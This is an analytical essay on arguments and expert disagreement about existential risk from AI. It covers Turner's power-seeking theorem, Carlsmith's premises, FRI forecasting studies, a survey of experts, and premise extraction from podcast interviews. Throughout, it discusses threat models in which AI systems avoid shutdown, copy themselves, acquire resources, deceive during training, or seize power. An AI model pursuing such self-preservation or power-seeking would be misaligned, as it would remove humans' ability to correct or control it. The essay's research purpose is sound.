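The formal attempt is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down for good, or enter a room with two positions and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and the agent does better by staying on in four of them. If the room has ten positions and all the rewards are different, shutdown is best in only 1 of every 11 assignments. Turner and colleagues concluded that most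 possible sets of rewards favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. They conjectured that agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad has three objections:

- **The theorem supports a different premise.** If a system is already trying to take over, avoiding shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't stop it. It doesn't show that the system would try. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has even argued that disempowering people might reduce a system's options, by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.
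- **The problem may be easy to fix.** Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the room has two positions and Dreamland has 100 states, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 98% of cases, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. Defenders might answer that a sensible agent would treat all 100 states as much the same. But then counting states tells us little about what such an agent would do.
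- **Counting possible values doesn't show how likely they are.** Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. If you shuffled the values he puts on these outcomes, most arrangements would favour a crime. That doesn't make him lucky to be decent, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made those other arrangements unlikely.

These objections seem to me to succeed against the theorem as evidence for catastrophic goal pursuit, since nobody trains AI systems by drawing their goals at random, but they don't show that the claim is false.

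Carlsmith's probabilistic argument does not need the strong claim as Thorstad words it. His premise 4 is only that some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek it to a catastrophic degree. The systems also don't need to share a plan to rule the world, since, as he told Aschenbrenner, humanity could lose power to many competing systems. Assuming that APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, his original credences for premises 3 to 5 multiply to about a 10% chance that events follow this path to disempowerment. He could agree that nobody has established catastrophic goal pursuit and keep the same estimate.

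But he can't get that estimate from the weak claim alone, because power would be useful for many goals whether the chance of disaster were 10% or one in a million. A defender of the probabilistic argument doesn't have to prove the strong claim, but does need some reason to think that some systems will have goals bad enough, and pursue them far enough, to disempower humanity. Thorstad's criticism of the informal argument is therefore still a reason to lower the estimate.

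He also argues that because governments are so concerned about AI, the argument for that concern should be equally strong. Whether it should be depends on what the concern is for. People insure their houses without a strong argument that the houses will burn down, and a 5% chance of existential catastrophe would justify a good deal of effort to prevent it. Governments do need some reason to think the chance is closer to 5% than to zero.

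### Testing the sceptics' arguments

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and his co-authors apply the same treatment to sceptics. The argument from human frailty is one of three that they put into numbered form. Another, which they call the distraction argument, goes roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
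   - It leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
   - It leads AI companies to focus public discussion on future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus legislation on AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

Conclusion: Talk of existential risk from AI distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

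The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues find premise 1 largely unsupported. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than talk of existential risk does, since it could have both attracted the investment and made people more worried.

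They also question premise 2, because attention to one kind of risk can draw attention to others, though they concede there may be some distraction.

The evidence about legislation is mixed. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians haven't lost sight of the present. But the legislature had already spent time on the vetoed bill, which is the kind of diversion the distraction argument is about.

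The argument also needs a further premise to support the conclusion many people want from it, that people should talk less about existential risk. The premise is that the distraction does more harm than the talk prevents. Whether that is true depends partly on how large the risk is, so people can't use the argument to avoid that question.

The argument from human frailty also has a fault in its first premise, that only human frailty makes AI an existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues object that several researchers might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a frailty too. But if every path to disaster counts as frailty, the premise is trivially true, and advice to reduce human frailty is little more than advice to prevent disasters.

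### Refuting an argument that nobody made

A critic who puts someone else's argument into numbered form often has to add a premise to make it valid. This is always possible, as Bensinger's premise 4 showed. But the person who made the argument may never have believed the added premise, so refuting it may not affect their actual view. Swoboda and colleagues say that they were less concerned with what particular sceptics think, and that their versions of the arguments may not fully capture those sceptics' views.

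Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument is harder to defend than it needs to be. Premise 1 lists four effects, so it is false if even one of them is missing. Someone might believe only that AI companies use distant dangers to avoid rules on their current products, and think that this alone is enough of a distraction. Four separate arguments, one for each effect, would be fairer. Most of the criticism would survive, because Swoboda and colleagues examine each effect separately, but they would have to defeat four arguments instead of one.

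Their third reconstruction, the checkpoints argument, changes the subject slightly. It concludes that people can prevent a catastrophe because they will have several chances to intervene, such as by refusing to build a superintelligence, keeping control of the resources it needs, or shutting it down. One of its sources is an essay by Blake Richards and colleagues, who also argued that the system would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips.

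In the numbered version, this dependence becomes another chance for people to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could probably get resources without human help, for example by making money on financial markets. But it could buy chips only if someone were making them, so Richards could accept that the system would get rich and still say it would want to keep people alive.

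Thorstad notes that he restates Carlsmith's conditional premises as unconditional claims. This matters little to his criticism, which is about the reasons for believing in power-seeking. But a reader who assigned probabilities to the unconditional claims and multiplied them would count some doubts more than once.

Häggström defends Müller and Cannon's two-premise argument and says that it captures an important part of how many researchers think. But Carlsmith's report, which came out a few months earlier, doesn't include the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Someone who agrees with Müller and Cannon might give a lower probability to Carlsmith's premise 3, because they think a highly intelligent system would reconsider a bad goal, but they couldn't dismiss his whole argument as equivocation.

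Defenders can misuse this complaint by saying, whenever someone finds a fault, that the real argument is a different one. The complaint is fair only if they write out that other argument so that critics can check it for gaps.

Critics can guard against mistakes in a reconstruction by showing it to people who hold the view before relying on it. Müller and Cannon thank Häggström for comments on drafts of their paper. After publication, one of them summarised the argument on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping readers would catch anything the two had missed.

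## What do argument maps and adversarial collaborations find?

A numbered list works well when each premise leads to the next and the last leads to the conclusion. Many disputes about AI risk aren't that linear. One claim may affect several parts of an argument, as in Bensinger's, where many reasons support more than one premise. Several routes may also lead to the same catastrophe.

Suppose a reader worries about two routes to catastrophe. In one, a deceptive AI system seizes power. In the other, people gradually hand power to systems that only seem trustworthy. Both depend on whether developers can detect deception during training, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that they can. If they can, she gives each route a 5% chance. If they can't, she gives the first 40% and the second 30%. Assuming the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of catastrophe by at least one route is about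 34%.

Suppose researchers prove that developers can detect deception. Her estimate should fall to about 10%. But if she had written a separate list for each route, she would have to remember to change both. Correcting only the list about seizing power would give her about 22%.

An argument map shows each claim once, with links to everything it affects. A reader could change her answer about detection, for example, in one place and follow the links to see what else has to change.

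### Two maps of the debate

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses in AI alignment. The diagram links the hypotheses to one another and to problems, proposed solutions and broader models. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was a PhD student, announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019).

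Cottier and Shah focused on controversial claims and didn't try to include every reason for or against an idea. They left out the orthogonality thesis, for example, because it was an important premise that people in AI safety seemed to agree on. That was sensible for a diagram meant to help researchers discuss their differences, but it makes the diagram less useful to outsiders. Müller and Cannon, whose objection depends on orthogonality, would have to add the thesis before they could point to it.

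*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) builds on this diagram, using a literature review and discussions with experts. Its model starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI. It then covers how people might build high-level machine intelligence, how its capabilities might grow, what objectives it might learn, how safety research could help, and how people might lose control.

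One path through those topics starts with whether people will build high-level machine intelligence with machine learning. If they do, the next question is whether training will produce mesa-optimizers, systems that have learned to pursue objectives of their own, which may differ from the one their developers trained them on. If it does, the question is whether safety research can detect or prevent the problem. If it can't, the path leads to the various ways of losing control.

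A reader who expects people to build advanced AI by simulating a brain, as Chalmers thought possible, can skip the question about mesa-optimizers but still has to consider loss of control. The speed of progress matters at two points, because rapid progress would leave researchers less time to prevent a failure and everyone else less time to respond to one. A list of premises would have to repeat the question about speed or leave out one of its effects.

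The MTAIR team planned to make the map first and then turn it into a quantitative model using experts' probabilities. It completed a version of the map and an initial software implementation that can take probability estimates. Collecting the experts' probabilities was still mostly a plan when the team introduced the project, and the 2022 report offers a tool for exploring the debate rather than a new estimate of the risk.

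Putting numbers on an argument map takes a lot of work, because a claim that depends on five yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of the 32 possible combinations of answers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* builds a smaller set of claims, Carlsmith's premises, into a model that represents uncertainty with probability distributions. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* is a later attempt to automate work like MTAIR's.

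### Measuring what an answer is worth

An argument map shows which questions are connected, but not which answer would change a forecast most. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to measure this. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simple networks of forecasting questions about AI risk. Each branch of a tree assumes that an earlier event has or hasn't happened. The aim is to find the events whose outcomes would be most informative about the final question.

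According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on a public forecasting site, the study involved 21 AI experts and highly skilled generalist forecasters. Its final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. FRI later invited the public to forecast this and the four earlier events that the study had found most informative. In one of these events, people shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power.

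A question is informative only if its answer is uncertain and different answers would lead to different forecasts. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's 2024 report on a related project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues measure how informative a question is by its "value of information". They give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

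The next step is to measure how far each answer would move her. This calculation, with logarithms to base 10, reproduces the report's result:

- If yes: 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) ≈ 0.00797
- If no: 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) ≈ 0.00267
- Weighted by how likely each answer is: 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

The most informative question possible is one whose answer would let Alice know for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On the same scale, that question is worth 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8), or about 0.217, so the question about copying and shutdown is worth about 2% as much. Its answer could move her forecast by eight percentage points, but she would still be very unsure whether there will be a catastrophe.

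### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

FRI chose the sceptics from an earlier forecasting tournament. These participants had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and FRI's researchers or other participants thought they had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

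The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated online and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts.

For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition is broader because it also includes a permanent takeover by AI systems that leaves billions of people alive.

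| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts may have had little to do with the debate. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response to AI from governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and policymakers were paying more attention.

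A narrow definition of catastrophe didn't explain the disagreement either. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median probability was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group.

The disagreement also doesn't seem to be a simple misunderstanding. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. One concerned participant summarised a sceptical argument as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for concern. Carlsmith and Soares had also disagreed about which outcome was conjunctive. Some participants still complained of misunderstandings, however, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

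Adversarial collaborations often have modest results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The best short-term crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four fuller questions. They estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI calculated what their forecast should be if it didn't.

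| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: forecast if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: forecast if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
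| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a group median, so a row doesn't describe any one person's view.

The two groups were waiting for different evidence. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry, but the median sceptic was hardly worried about alignment. Faster economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of powerful AI, would not change the median forecast in either group.

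For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable, but the change alone wouldn't show what the information was, so the question doesn't identify a premise that the two sides could discuss.

The first event in the table was the best crux for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair on their measure, the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

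If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would move only to 0.22%, but Yael would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, leaving a gap of about 19 points. Blake put the chance that evaluators would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22%.

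They report that the answer to the best crux would reduce the gap by an expected 5.35%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. The difference seems to arise because they calculated the 5.35% with a logarithmic measure and then applied it to the gap in percentage points.

Even this depends on whose probability for the crux is right. By Yael's figures, the expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect her own forecast to fall on average, and Blake's hardly moves. By Blake's figures, the expected gap is 20.9 points, and it is smaller only because Blake thinks evaluators are less likely to find the abilities than Yael does.

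The same effect can push people apart. Riley, another concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the named alignment researchers halved their estimates but raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and wouldn't change it either way. She also thought the researchers were very unlikely to halve their estimates. Combining her probability that they would with Riley's gives about 5%, so the expected gap between the two participants' risk estimates grows from 30 to about 33 percentage points.

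Cruxes that resolve by 2030 may explain so little of the disagreement partly because a catastrophe could still happen in the 70 years after that. The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1% or more.

The answers were also unstable. The concerned group's median probability for the dangerous abilities was 40% after ten minutes on the question and 25% after an hour on a nearly identical version. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that, with so few participants, chance could explain much of the ranking of the cruxes.

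*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often divide the world up differently, so comparing their answers to the same conditional questions may not show why they disagree, even with more participants. One alternative is to take another person's breakdown of a problem and fill in your own probabilities, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

Most of the agreement expected from the best crux would come if evaluators did not find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because a yes requires METR, or a similar group, to conclude that AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. Breaking into a company demonstrates some related skills but not all three abilities. FRI would need new forecasts from the same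 people to find out whether events since 2023 have brought the two groups closer.

### What the groups disagree about after 2030

The groups agreed that AI would probably become very capable this century, a point that could have divided them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

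FRI asked the concerned group and the sceptics when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main long-term disagreements:

- How long it will take AI to far exceed human abilities in every relevant area.
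- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether it will remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone.
- How well society will respond to the danger.

The last two resemble the main disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters who judged his premises, which was about whether people could contain a serious failure.

The gap was much smaller when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as AI halving the human population or making people very unhappy. The sceptics' median probability that at least one would happen was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The two groups may have had different outcomes in mind, but the figures suggest that much of the dispute is about timing, and that someone sceptical of catastrophe by 2100 may still think AI is dangerous.

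Some differences were not specifically about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large animals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Someone with that attitude might find every premise in a list plausible and still give the conclusion little weight, so their disagreement would not show up as a rejected premise.

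### What predicts an expert's opinion?

FRI chose people because they disagreed strongly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group of 111 people who worked on or studied AI. About 66% were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, many of whom had published at a major machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. People with strong views about AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

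Participants said how well they knew eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short article chosen at random. They also said when, if ever, people should build AGI.

Field used Bensinger's idea of STEM-level AGI but raised the required ability from roughly human level to doing better research than the best human scientists. Someone who answered in Field's survey that AGI was too far away to worry about might therefore answer differently under Bensinger's definition.

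| Statement | Agreed before the reading |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

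If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. These views are compatible, so the 77% figure is a poor measure of how large people think the risk is.

Field found that people who thought AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that humans could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this seeing AI as a "controllable tool", and contrasts it with seeing AI as an "uncontrollable agent". These correlations don't prove that experts form two separate camps, because they could also come from people spread evenly between the two views.

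Familiarity with AI safety terms predicted some of these beliefs. Of the people who were at least fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

That may be true of some people, but the survey doesn't establish it. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, both knew the terms and were much more worried than the others, so they could account for part of the correlation. The articles were a better test of whether information changes minds, because Field assigned them at random. They had no clear effect,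 but they took only a few minutes to read, and only 87 participants got past that stage.

FRI's project is also evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity explains most scepticism. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and could summarise them well, yet their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. But most of them were superforecasters rather than AI researchers, and FRI selected them for their low forecasts, so an AI researcher who had never heard the arguments might react differently.

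### One idea as a premise, a crux and a predictor

Instrumental convergence appears in both of these studies as well as in the numbered arguments, and plays a different role in each.

Yudkowsky's list for Caplan includes it as a premise, and Caplan accepted it without becoming worried. Readers can learn from a premise what an argument relies on, but not what would change a particular person's mind.

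FRI tested instrumental convergence as a crux by asking whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing convergent goals by 2030. The concerned group thought this was 65% likely and the sceptics 14%, but the answer had no informational value for the median forecaster in either group. One participant thought such behaviour wouldn't be hard to demonstrate, and another thought the answer depended entirely on who was judging. Both groups still considered instrumental convergence important, and they cared much more about whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown than about these demonstrations. Testing a crux measures how much a particular event would change someone's forecast, so a badly chosen event can make an important premise look unimportant.

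In Field's survey, the better experts knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

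Many people who didn't know the term may have accepted the idea behind it, since 51% of Field's participants thought advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives. A predictor can help someone guess which experts are worried, but they would have to ask about the premises to find out why.

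## Can premises be extracted from what experts say in public?

Carlsmith's reviewers and FRI's participants answered questions written for them. Many of the best-known people in the debate have never done this, but have talked about AI for hours in interviews. In *Why They Disagree*, Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak, who study organisations, use language models to find the premises in this kind of talk. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a revised version is dated 29 September 2026.

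The revised version covers 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews that began in 2018. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions from them about the risks and effects of AI, including 209 about existential risk.

### Five types of premise

Truong and her co-authors treat an opinion as the end of a chain of premises, which they sort into five types:

| Type | What it does | Example from the podcast |
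|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Says what a term means or what belongs in a category | Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine. (Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist) |
| Factual | Says what is or was the case, without explaining why | Developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet. (Eliezer Yudkowsky) |
| Forecast | Says what will happen, without explaining why | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. (Yann LeCun, AI researcher) |
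| Causal | Says that one thing produces, prevents or changes another | Automation produces gaps in wealth. (Ray Dalio, investor) |
| Evaluative | Says that something is good or bad | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable. (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI) |

The types matter because they may need different remedies. Koçak and Puranam argue elsewhere that research can help when people disagree about facts or causes, while a disagreement about values may call for negotiation.

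### How the models build and compare chains

Language models first summarise what a guest said about a topic, then turn the summary into a conclusion, a list of premises and the links between them. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, work separately on each task, and a third compares their answers and produces the final version. The median chain has five premises.

The models also add implicit premises where a chain needs them to reach its conclusion. For instance, Yampolskiy said that guaranteeing permanent AI safety would mean keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. 76% of the conclusions rest on at least one implicit premise.

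Next, the models label each conclusion by topic and attitude. On existential risk, this gave 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person gave 9,182 pairs.

For each pair, the models check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they look for places where the premises conflict, called divergences. A root divergence doesn't depend on any other, and a pair can have several. A derivative divergence would disappear if the speakers settled the root divergence it depends on.

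### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The models attributed 15 premises to LeCun in this comparison. He expects developers to build a system as smart as a cat first, then work upwards, adding guardrails as they go. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining its design over decades. He thinks people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

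Yampolskiy's argument has eight premises. He expects AI systems to modify themselves eventually. He says a system that does this could store parts of its code outside itself, so nobody could guarantee how it would behave. People can recover from ordinary cybersecurity failures, but he thinks an existential failure would leave no second chance. He concludes that controlling a superintelligence is like building a perpetual motion machine, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

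The models found seven divergences between the two chains, of which three are roots:

- **Forecast:** LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time to add guardrails. Yampolskiy expects self-modifying systems that nobody can control permanently.
- **Causal:** LeCun thinks good AI systems can counter rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.
- **Factual:** LeCun says countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy says existential risks allow no second chance, so that record doesn't apply.

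The other four derive from the forecast. They are about whether gradually adding guardrails works, whether developers can reliably build in obedience, whether better systems are safer, and which of the two analogies fits AI.

This is a helpful guide to a long argument, but some of the sorting is doubtful. In both the causal and factual roots, a claim of LeCun's conflicts with the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that there is no second chance. If they agreed about whether people could recover from a serious failure, both roots would probably disappear, so the models may have counted one disagreement twice under different types. Yampolskiy could also accept that progress will be gradual and still deny that anyone can verify a self-modifying system, in which case the divergence about obedience isn't derivative.

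The pair might not even meet the paper's own test for a disagreement. One person could believe both that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and that the risk is manageable, as most people do about jet engines. The two conclusions conflict only if a guarantee is required, and neither chain has a premise about how much risk is acceptable.

The comparison also misses a disagreement that other writers consider important. LeCun says that evolution gave social species a desire to dominate, and that developers have no significant incentive to give it to AI. A believer in instrumental convergence would answer that an AI system could seek power without that desire. Nothing in this chain of Yampolskiy's addresses the point, so the models had nothing to compare LeCun's claim with.

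### What the disagreements are about

Guests use some types of premise more often than others, so finding which types cause the most disagreement requires comparing each type's share of the roots with its share of all premises. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's chains contain 23 premises, of which 12 are factual (52%), seven are causal (30%), three are forecasts (13%) and one is definitional (4%). Only one of the three roots is factual, although about half of the premises are. Another root is a forecast, although forecasts make up only 13% of the premises.

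The authors averaged these proportions over all the disagreeing pairs to get a base rate for each type. They did the same for two other debates, about AI's effects on jobs and on social relationships. In this table, the base rate follows each result in brackets:

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
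| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts together make up about 66% of the roots but only 39% of the premises. The guests seem to disagree mainly about how AI systems work and what will happen, and much less about values. Values make up 11% of the roots but 16% of all divergences, so some conflicts over values would disappear if the speakers first agreed on something else. FRI's four main long-term disagreements were not about values either.

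The low figure for facts may be due more to the interview format than to the topic of AI. Guests mention many facts that nobody disputes, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. Facts fall short of their base rate by 20 to 27 percentage points in all three debates, and a debate about nuclear power or vaccines might show a similar gap.

The authors also had the models group the arguments by causal mechanism, then sorted the mechanisms themselves into a few underlying questions. For existential risk, there are five. A chain can count towards more than one:

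| Question | Optimistic chains | Pessimistic chains |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can AI gain decisive capabilities? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer AI's motivation, alignment and control? | 29 | 35 |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 12 | 16 |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or replace it? | 20 | 16 |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 |

The question about precaution has no counterpart among Carlsmith's six premises, though it resembles the implicit premise about waiting that a reviewer found in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several of the optimistic chains under this question leave open that AI could be dangerous but give priority to other threats, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases.

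### Jobs and relationships

Optimists and pessimists contradict each other much less often about jobs and relationships than about existential risk. The models judged the conclusions incompatible in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about relationships. For example, someone can believe both that AI will create new jobs and that it will hurt truck drivers.

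When guests do disagree about jobs, the root is most often a forecast. The economist Paul Krugman and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee have two root divergences, one about whether AI is already displacing workers on a large scale and one about whether it will. Better measurement could settle the first, and time could partly settle the second, so the authors consider this debate the easiest of the three to resolve. But their claims about the present could both be true, since Krugman says that robots are not taking all the jobs and Lee says that software can replace some routine ones.

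Altman and Dalio agree that AI and automation will eliminate jobs. They disagree on four underlying questions, two causal and two evaluative. The causal questions are whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will correct itself. The evaluative questions are whether the change is desirable overall and whether harm to many people calls for emergency action even if the average person benefits.

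Values matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, said 80% of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this but worried about dating platforms filling up with AI personas, because he values real human interaction. The models classed all three divergences between Kuyda and Huberman as evaluative.

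Even so, causal claims are the most common root of disagreement in this debate, at 42%. Value judgements' share of the roots is only four percentage points above their base rate, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −9 to +17 points. The guests make more value judgements when they talk about relationships, but the study can't show that these judgements cause more than their share of the disagreement.

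### Premises the guests never stated

Two people checked 200 of the extracted chains. They found no invented content and had no reservations about 196 of them. One reviewer thought that three conclusions were too brief or vague and that the models had left out a fourth. The same reviewer had noticed in an earlier round that the models altered some premises, and both reviewers found the newer chains much better.

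That is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a chain. It is weaker evidence that the chains match the interviews, because the reviewers seem to have compared the chains with the models' own summaries and so could have missed errors in those summaries. A reviewer also cannot confirm that a guest believes a premise the guest never stated.

Some of the results depend on premises that the models supplied. In the comparison of Altman and Dalio, three of the four roots, including both evaluative ones, rely on a premise supplied for Dalio. He would probably accept these premises, since the models also recorded him as concluding that automation's effects are an emergency that won't resolve itself. But the authors present this as a rare pair who disagree as much about values as about mechanisms, and Dalio didn't state the values on his side.

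The number of premises the models add also depends on the method they use. In an earlier version of the paper, about 96% of chains had an implicit premise, and more than 90% of moral premises were implicit. In that version, Yampolskiy's chain from the same interview had 31 premises, including five moral premises that the models had added, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. The models found a single root of his disagreement with LeCun, about whether people can control advanced AI at all, and classed it as factual. In the revised version, his chain has eight premises, none of them moral, and the disagreement has three roots.

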